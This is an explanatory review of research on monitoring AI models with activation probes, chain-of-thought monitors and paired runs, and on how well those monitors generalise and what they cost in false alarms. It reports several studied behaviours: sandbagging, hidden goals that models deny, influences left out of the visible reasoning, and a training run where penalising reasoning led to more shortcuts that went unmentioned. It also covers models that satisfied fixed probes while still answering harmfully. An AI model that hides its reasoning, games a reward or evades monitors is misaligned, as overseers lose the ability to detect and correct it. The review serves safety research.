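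Knowing where the causal features were was not enough by itself. The score of an ordinary probe trained on those features also fell on the currency task, from 0.955 to 0.693. Counterfactual simulation also needs a good account of how the model solves the task. That account was largely missing for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and the method did slightly worse there than the model's confidence on familiar questions.

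These results don't contradict those on brackets, because the two studies predicted different things. Li and colleagues used patterns across many models to predict which rule a model follows, and a by-product of learning a rule can reveal which one the model learned. Huang and colleagues predicted whether a given model's individual answers were right, and for that it matters whether the model's usual mechanism worked on that occasion. Their results are also weak evidence about differences between models, since they would have to locate the features again in each model.

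### Explanations that fit too easily

A developer who relies on an explanation of how a model works needs some assurance that it is the right one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested how many explanations fit a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

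One search found 85 parts of the network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, the units in each part could be labelled as logic gates in 536 consistent ways, giving about 45,500 explanations in total. A second search started from two candidate algorithms and looked for internal states that responded to interventions as each algorithm predicts. It found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

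The median number of explanations found by the first kind of search rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may differ, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

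XOR has only four possible inputs, and every explanation gives the right output for all of them. The explanations differ only in how they describe the network's workings, so this ambiguity is harmless by the definition of the blind spot. It becomes a problem when a developer uses an explanation to predict behaviour on untested inputs.

Lee, Liu and colleagues give an example from translation into Spanish, where "doctor" needs a grammatical gender. If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man a doctor, a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form might respond to doctors or to men. The model is biased only if the neuron responds to doctors. Like the two sensors, these two possibilities can be told apart only on new inputs, such as a sentence about a female doctor.

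*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists cases in which probes, sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits have found plausible explanations in networks with random weights. Its title compares these results to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the large number of comparisons.

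In the paper's demonstration, a simple probe used activations from an untrained language model to predict, better than chance, whether film reviews were positive. A network with random weights still passes on information about the words in its input, so the probe could pick up the sentiment of the text. A probe that reads only what the text contains can't separate a safe model from an unsafe one, just as a monitor that gets only the prompt can't.

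The paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised versions of the network. If the real network's result beats all of 20 randomised ones, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. This control exposes false discoveries, but it doesn't distinguish between explanations that all fit a trained network. To do that, researchers have to narrow the explanations they allow or make more informative interventions, much as an evaluator adds a probe that separates the remaining candidates.

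### What activations add to a transcript

Even a correct internal reading may add nothing to what the text already shows. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether tools that read activations help predict a model's behaviour better than its transcript alone.

An automated system first searched ordinary conversations for unexpected behaviour, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story. An investigating agent then made different edits to the prompt and measured how often the behaviour occurred across 30 responses. This produced thousands of questions about whether a particular edit would change a particular behaviour, each with a measured answer.

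A second agent, in the main experiments Claude Opus 4.8, had to answer these questions from the original transcript. In some runs it could also make five calls to one of three tools:

- an activation oracle, which is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations;
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words;
- a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features, only a few of them active at once.

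None of the tools improved on the transcript alone. This held across two target models, three families of predicting models, and several attempts to get the agents to use the tools better.

The tools helped in some cases. For example, one model had made a coding error because of misleading parameter names, and a tool's description of the model's activations pointed the agent to that cause. But other descriptions missed the relevant information or misled the agent, which cancelled the gains. The descriptions usually mentioned the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the agent could already see in the transcript, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

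Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading too much into this. Most of the behaviours were fairly simple, while developers often use such tools to investigate questions such as whether a model was concealing something. The three tools had also helped in earlier tests on models with specially trained quirks, but those tests may have been easier than ordinary use because fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave strong traces in the activations. Still, the new test closely resembles what developers do in practice, and its answers can be checked. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims from these tools are only suggestive.

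The test compared sources of information about one model at a time. It did not include two models whose transcripts matched but who behaved differently elsewhere, so it doesn't show that activations would fail to separate such models.

Probes can also be useful without revealing anything new. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that probes detected conversations with potentially serious consequences about as well as medium-sized language models that read the text, with roughly a millionth of the computation. A developer can therefore check far more conversations with the same amount of computation, leaving fewer unread.

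### Missing information or a badly chosen direction

When a probe fails on new data, the activations may lack the information it needs, or the probe may be relying on the wrong direction in them. The second can happen because a probe is a small trained model, and its training can be underspecified. Suppose that in the training data deceptive replies have activations (1, 1) and honest ones (−1, −1). Probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both separate them perfectly. If deceptive replies in new data have activations (−1, 1) and honest ones (1, −1), the second probe still classifies every reply correctly, but the first gets them all wrong.

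Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found this problem in a deception probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other data sets. On sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse than it can, the probe's AUROC was only 0.606.

They then kept only the 100 directions in which activations varied most in the role-playing data. Probes trained on sandbagging examples in this smaller space reached 0.869 on held-out examples. The reduced activations therefore still contained information about sandbagging, but the original probe had learned a direction that missed it.

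The sandbagging probe's score of 0.869 does not prove that it detects deception in general, because it might be picking up some surface feature of the sandbagging data set. Yoo and Skapars partly addressed this doubt with a further experiment, in which they used sandbagging labels to choose about 14 of the 100 directions but trained the probe only on role-playing examples. It reached 0.832, so the role-playing data did contain a contrast that carried over to sandbagging.

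Finding the right directions was much harder without labels from the new data. Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each direction from its most extreme examples and judge how well it would generalise. Using the 19 best-rated directions raised the AUROC on sandbagging only to 0.662. The same method did much better on a data set about false reports of insider trading, raising the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881. All these results come from one layer of one model, with one source of training data.

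How well a probe carries over to new kinds of conversation also depends on what it detects. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instructions. All three reached an AUROC of about 0.98 when training and test examples came from the same kinds of conversation. When they were trained on one kind of real conversation and tested on the others, the median AUROC was 0.87 for high-stakes situations, 0.75 for harmful replies and 0.59 for following instructions.

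A developer can fix a badly chosen direction with examples of the missing kind, but missing information requires a different layer or another channel. Yoo and Skapars's best probes and Checkervarty's all needed labelled examples from the setting where they would be used, and developers may not have these for the behaviour that worries them most. Without such examples, a fixed probe can miss that behaviour even if the activations it reads contain the information needed to detect it.

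### Fixed probes on updated models

Developers regularly compress or fine-tune a model after training its probes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested what happens if the probes stay the same. The benchmark consists of 2,520 tests covering two models (with two billion and seven billion parameters), four kinds of probe, twelve kinds of update, and different layers and training samples.

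Compression by quantization did little damage to the probes. Depending on the method, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 0.8% to 3.3% of tests, and no probe fell below 0.70, which Duan treats as the minimum for a useful probe. Fine-tuning with small add-on matrices lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of tests, and about 14% fell below 0.70.

The kind of probe mattered as well. The table includes both compression and fine-tuning.

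| What the probe detects | Median AUROC before update | Drop of at least 0.05 | Below 0.70 after update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Unsafe requests among safe ones that resemble them | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% |

The information usually remained after the update. In 42 tests, retraining the probe on the new activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Fine-tuning had mostly changed the direction that encoded the information, so the old probe was no longer aligned with it.

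Duan also repaired probes without new labels. The method runs the old and new models on the same prompts and fits a matrix that maps the new activations as closely as possible to the old ones. The old probe then reads the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 damaged probes in a set of 216, although Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. For personal information, AUROC returned almost exactly to its original level.

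The repair assumes that a prompt should give the same reading before and after the update. That suits Duan's probes, because all four detect properties of the prompt, such as whether it contains personal information, that don't depend on which model receives it. It suits a deception probe less well. If an update has made a model deceptive on prompts it used to answer honestly, mapping its new activations onto the old ones could hide the change the developer needs to detect. A deception probe needs fresh examples of the updated model's behaviour, with labels that don't come from the probe.

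The benchmark doesn't cover separately pretrained models, which are a harder case. Their internal directions may not correspond to the old model's at all, and even models that give nearly the same answers can have representations that no linear map can align. Li and colleagues could compare separately trained models because attention weights refer to positions in the text, which are the same for every model. Since a probe's weights refer to one model's internal directions, a developer who switches to a new pretraining run should expect to train and test the probe again.

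## Whether added probes miss the same things, and what they cost in false alarms

Experiments can show how often an added monitor meets Mahran's join criterion by separating situations that existing monitors cannot. They can also show how much harmless activity a wider set of monitors flags, and what happens to a monitor's readings once developers train models on those readings.

### Five readers of the same reasoning

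Duzan and Cooper Stickland used paired runs to find cases in which an irrelevant detail had changed a reasoning model's answer. A GPT-5 monitor, told which detail to look for, then read the model's chain of thought and judged whether that detail had influenced the answer. Each detail came in two forms. In the implicit form, it appeared without any instruction to use it, for example as a passing remark by the user. In the explicit form, the prompt told the model to act on the detail and not to mention doing so.

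The table shows the share of changed answers for which the monitor detected the influence.

| Task | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices, such as flights | 16% | 62% |
| Rating essays, patients or job applicants | 57% | 68% |
| Multiple-choice questions with patterned examples | 19% | 60% |
| Choosing a software library | 93% | 94% |

Models explicitly ordered to hide something tended to mention the order in their reasoning, where the monitor could read it. A passing remark was harder to catch because it often changed the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

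Duzan and Cooper Stickland ran four more monitors on the same reasoning, for every task except rating, to find out whether another monitor would catch what GPT-5 missed. Two used the original instructions with a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other two used GPT-5 with new instructions, either to analyse the reasoning freely or to quote every relevant passage before judging. The last column below, calculated from the five separate detection rates, gives the share that at least one monitor would have caught if their misses had been unrelated.

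| Task and form | Best single monitor | Any of the five | Any of the five, if misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices, implicit | 23% | 27% | 53% |
| Multiple choice, implicit | 20% | 21% | 63% |
| Everyday choices, explicit | 83% | 88% | over 99% |
| Multiple choice, explicit | 60% | 62% | 99% |

In the implicit cases, adding four monitors to the best one raised detection by four points on one task and one point on the other. The monitors' misses also overlapped in the explicit cases, although the best monitor already caught most of the influences there.

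The five monitors may have overlooked the same evidence, or the text may not have contained any. A human reader's check supports the second explanation. The reader judged 120 cases, drawn from all four tasks and both forms, without seeing the main monitor's verdicts. In 80 of these cases, the answer had changed but the monitor had found no influence. The reader found an influence in only 4 of those 80. The three Claude models in the study provide only a summary of their reasoning, which may have left out some evidence.

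A model's text contains more evidence when the model needs to work through the detail in writing. Duzan and Cooper Stickland replaced some remarks about everyday choices with chains of facts about company ownership, so that a model had to trace several links to see which option the criticism applied to. Detection rose from 12% to 51%. A well-meant instruction to concentrate on practical factors cut detection of the ordinary remarks from 16% to 5%, though models changed their answers about as often (42% of the time, compared with 43% before).

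In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much language models' mistakes overlap beyond what the models' accuracies alone would produce. The overlap was larger among more capable models, and language models used as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. This seems to conflict with the estimate by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues that the error shared by separately trained copies shrinks faster than their disagreement, but that estimate concerns next-word prediction within families of similar models, whereas Goel and colleagues compared models from different developers on test questions. The result from Goel and colleagues is therefore more relevant to a developer who hopes to get an independent judgment by using another company's model.

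### Why agreement does not settle a question

Models can also agree because they all leave out the same possibility. Sevi and Laulainen give the example of chemists who have never measured a compound containing both element A and element B. Let h be the amount of A times the amount of B, which is zero in every compound measured so far. If a formula g fits the chemists' data, so does g + λh for any number λ.

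Suppose chemistry allows λ to be anything from −8 to 8. In a compound that is half A and half B, h is 0.25, so the predictions that fit the data range from g − 2 to g + 2. An ensemble whose members all use g and leave out h gives a single prediction, so its disagreement is 0 even though the predictions that fit the data span a range of 4.

Ensemble disagreement is therefore one-sided evidence. If two models fit the data but disagree about a new compound, the data don't settle the question. If they agree, the question may still be open, because the ensemble can never disagree more than the full set of admissible models and may disagree much less.

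On real materials, disagreement was a poor guide to which pairs of elements were difficult, and Sevi and Laulainen found that different learning methods struggled with the same pairs. Twenty joint measurements were enough to rank pairs by difficulty, but not to estimate the size of the errors reliably. Pretraining didn't make up for missing labels either. When they removed the labels of compounds containing both elements of a pair, models using a fixed representation from a model pretrained on materials data became worse at ranking such compounds by stability for 90% of 30 pairs. The loss was larger than when they removed a matched amount of other data.

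Paired runs can reveal an influence that all five monitors missed because it never appears in the reasoning. They help a monitor in the same way that joint measurements help the chemists.

### A channel with different information

A probe on activations can sometimes separate cases that look identical to anyone reading the text. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained such probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false. Nearly all of these falsehoods were evident from the transcript or from well-known facts, so the researchers could label them without knowing what a particular model believed.

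They then tested the probes on model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw or goal. Two of them denied having the same hidden goal, one falsely and the other truthfully. With the reasoning removed, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure, but a probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set beforehand, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

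Karvonen and colleagues found that activation tools added nothing to a transcript, but they did not make this comparison between models with matching transcripts. The two organisms also have different weights, so a probe could respond to some other difference between them. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in another test probes distinguished transcripts about a model's actual hidden goal from transcripts about other goals, with an AUROC of up to 0.997. A goal that arose in ordinary training might not leave as strong a trace as one that researchers deliberately trained in.

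The probes added much less where the misconduct was already evident from the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave agents a task with a hidden side task and measured how well monitors could identify the steps that served the side task. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one set of scenarios and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The probes' main advantage there was needing far less computation.

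### Evidence that monitors leave unused

A monitor can miss something even when it has the information needed to catch it. Xu measured how much of the available evidence language models use when they check whether one customer's data has leaked to another. In the test, a user asks an assistant for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the monitor must decide whether the value in the reply belongs to that user.

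There are 40 kinds of detail, each with four interchangeable values. In the hardest version, a coin flip decides which of two values belongs to the user, so the reply provides no evidence of a leak and the total variation distance is 0. In the easiest version, a leaked value is always of the wrong type, such as a blood type instead of an address, and the distance is 1. Xu could mix the two versions to set the distance anywhere in between and know exactly how accurate the best possible monitor would be.

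Nine language models served as monitors, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. At distance 0 they all performed at chance, and no monitor can do better there. At distance 1 their balanced accuracy averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. A 20-line program that checked whether the value was on the list for the requested field scored 100%.

When Xu added an instruction telling the monitors to consider whether the value was the right kind for the field, the average score of seven models rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. Xu could not explain the remaining 16-point shortfall. In the hardest version, the same instruction left the models at chance, as the total variation bound requires. More capable models showed no clear advantage, but a comparison of nine models could detect only a large advantage, and all nine are well behind the best models of late 2026.

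The first version of this test also had a shared miss. Xu had written the pairs of values by hand, and two leading language models, acting as judges, approved all 40 as containing no clues. But the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be ordered. A split this uneven would happen by chance about once in 37,000 attempts. A monitor could therefore beat chance by treating large values as suspicious. Correcting the pairs overturned three of Xu's findings, including the finding that no procedure could help one of the models.

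### Imagined and executed second runs

When the reply alone provides no evidence, the monitor needs a second run of the same request with a different customer's data in the system. If the value in the reply changes, that value must have come from somebody else's data. Xu gave monitors this extra information and tested them with and without an explicit rule to compare the two values and block the reply if they differed.

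| Information | Balanced accuracy without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% (second run imagined) |
| One run and an executed second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the user's true stored value | 68.2% | 100% |

Asking the monitor to imagine the second run did not help. The imagined value matched the real one 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four possible values. Usually the monitor repeated the value it had already seen, then approved the reply because the two values were the same. Xu also let the monitors answer that they could not verify the reply. In cases where no monitor could have known, they chose that answer only 12.6% of the time.

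Executing a second run supplied the missing information, but the monitors used it well only when they also had the rule. Results were similar on data from a real security flaw in server software, where accuracy was 51.0% with one run and 92.6% with a second run and the rule.

The procedure was less reliable for an assistant that agrees with whatever the user says. Comparing runs with opposite user opinions gave an average of 83.9%, but individual monitors ranged from 50% to 100%, and GPT-4o did worse with the rule (89%) than without it (99%). Two of the seven monitors also lost up to 39 points as a session grew from 2 to 64 turns, while the others stayed level or improved. Good results for one monitor on one kind of fault are therefore weak evidence about another monitor or another fault.

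### The price of watching more channels

When a developer investigates every case that any monitor flags, adding monitors can increase the number of false alarms but never reduce it. If each of five monitors flags 2% of harmless cases, together they flag between 2% and 10%, depending on how much their false alarms overlap.

Comparing runs has the same problem. A language model seldom words a reply the same way twice, so a rule that blocks every reply whose wording changes would block nearly everything. Xu first avoided this by having the monitor compare only the requested value. With two runs, two different customers' values match one time in four, and the monitor misses the leak. It therefore catches 75% of leaks and passes all the harmless replies, for a balanced accuracy of 87.5%. With four runs, all the values match only once in 64, and balanced accuracy rises to 99.2%. The language models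 came very close to these figures, at 88.4% and 99.3%.

This narrow comparison fails when the leak is elsewhere in the reply, such as in a detail the assistant mentions in passing. Xu compared it with a broad rule that treats any difference as suspicious.

| Comparison | Leaks caught in the requested value | Leaks caught elsewhere | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
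| Broad | 100% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

If leaks were equally common in both places, the narrow comparison would have a balanced accuracy of about 75% and the broad one about 60%. If the monitors had applied the broad rule literally, they would have flagged every harmless reply, but most missed some of the rewording. GPT-4o missed the most, flagging only 6% of harmless replies but catching only 40% of the leaks outside the requested value.

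#### A formula for the trade-off

Xu derives how accurate such a comparison can be. Suppose a reply has several channels, such as the requested value, the greeting and a remark about an earlier order. The monitor watches some of them and flags the reply if any watched channel differs between the two runs. Let P be the chance that a leak falls in a watched channel, and β the chance that no watched channel varies harmlessly.

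1. If there is no leak, the monitor passes the reply with probability β, so the false alarm rate is 1 − β.
2. A leak in a watched channel always causes a flag. This happens with probability P.
3. A leak in an unwatched channel, which has probability 1 − P, causes a flag only if a watched channel happens to vary harmlessly. That has probability 1 − β.
4. The monitor therefore catches a share P + (1 − P)(1 − β) = 1 − (1 − P)β of the leaks.
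5. Averaging this with the share β of harmless replies that it passes gives

balanced accuracy = ½·[1 − (1 − P)β + β] = ½·(1 + P·β).

Watching another channel raises P but lowers β. Suppose ten channels are equally likely to carry the leak, and each varies harmlessly with probability q, independently of the others. Watching s of them gives P = s/10 and β = (1 − q)ˢ.

| Channels watched | False alarms, q = 20% | Balanced accuracy, q = 20% | False alarms, q = 1% | Balanced accuracy, q = 1% |
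|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 54% | 1% | 55% |
| 4 | 59% | 58% | 4% | 69% |
| 5 | 67% | 58% | 5% | 74% |
| 10 | 89% | 55% | 10% | 95% |

When 20% of comparisons in a channel differ harmlessly, watching four or five channels works best, but even that is hardly better than guessing. When only 1% differ harmlessly, it is best for the developer to watch all ten.

Under this formula, adding a channel that carries the leak with probability p raises accuracy only if (P + p)(1 − q) > P, or equivalently p(1 − q)/q > P. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.2, the left side is 0.4, so adding channels helps until the monitor covers 40% of the possible leaks. The fifth channel leaves accuracy unchanged, and the sixth lowers it. With q = 0.01, the left side is 9.9, so every channel helps.

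Richer replies make leaks harder to detect accurately. With 100 equally likely channels and q = 20%, it is still best to watch four or five, but they cover only 4% or 5% of possible leaks, and accuracy drops to 50.8%. Xu concludes that developers should concentrate on reducing harmless variation, for instance by comparing the meaning of two replies instead of their wording. The derivation assumes that channels vary independently. If the same rewording affects several channels at once, watching all of them causes fewer false alarms than the formula predicts.

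Balanced accuracy can also make a monitor look more practical than it is, because real leaks are rare. If one reply in 10,000 contains a leak, the monitor with ten quiet channels and 95% balanced accuracy catches it but also flags about 960 of the harmless replies. A person or a more expensive monitor then has to sort through them.

### When developers train on the readings

Developers also use monitor readings to decide which models to keep and how to train them, which changes what the readings mean. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate models take shortcuts, and a monitor flags eight of the ten and no others. A developer who discards those eight cuts the share of bad models from 10% to about 2%. But all 92 remaining models get a clean reading from that monitor, so only a monitor that reads something else could help find the last two.

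During training, a monitor's reading can improve while the model's behaviour gets worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a solution that earns a good score without doing the task as intended. The run did not feed into any production model.

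According to Google's safety card for the model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over training, while features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

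Someone who tracked only the vocabulary of the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. If the features of the solutions fairly measure the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to 46. Dragan and Popa present the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues say that other developers have made similar mistakes, and they expect that monitors may have to work without readable reasoning in future.

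#### Probes that change with the model

Training on internal readings can go wrong in the same way, but it doesn't have to. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes for harmful or dishonest replies as the main training signal. The model wrote replies, the probes scored its activations, and training pushed the activations towards what the probes classed as harmless or honest. A second term in the training objective kept the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary requests.

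When the probes stayed fixed, the models soon satisfied them completely but kept giving harmful answers, scoring above 0.40 on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (most harmful). Harmfulness fell substantially when the researchers updated the probes after every change to the model, and general ability stayed close to its original level. In a separate honesty experiment, a reasoning model's score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one updated linear probe per layer, and to 0.75 with several.

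The researchers then trained new linear probes on the finished models. The new probes detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the two original models. For dishonesty, the AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. Probes trained from scratch could also detect harmfulness in the models trained against fixed probes. The information was still in the activations, but the old probes no longer lined up with it, much as Duan found after ordinary fine-tuning.

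These results support updating the probes, but the AUROC figures are less reassuring about later monitoring than they seem. The new probes were trained on the same kind of labelled texts as the old ones and tested on further examples of that kind. The results therefore show that the models still represented harmful and harmless text differently, but not that a probe would catch the harmful replies that a trained model still gives. The models were also fairly small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers leave open what stronger training pressure would do.

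The harmfulness probes also allowed the model to be harmless in odd ways. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of replies to harmful requests. One model, asked how to make a bomb, gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, claiming that a "bomb" is a delicious dish. Others often produced garbled text. The honesty experiment had no such side effect, and the model openly challenged false claims.

Updating worked because the researchers had examples labelled without using the probes. Google likewise found the effect of its penalty by examining the solutions as well as the reasoning. A developer who trains a model on one reading therefore needs another source of evidence about its behaviour that is kept out of training.
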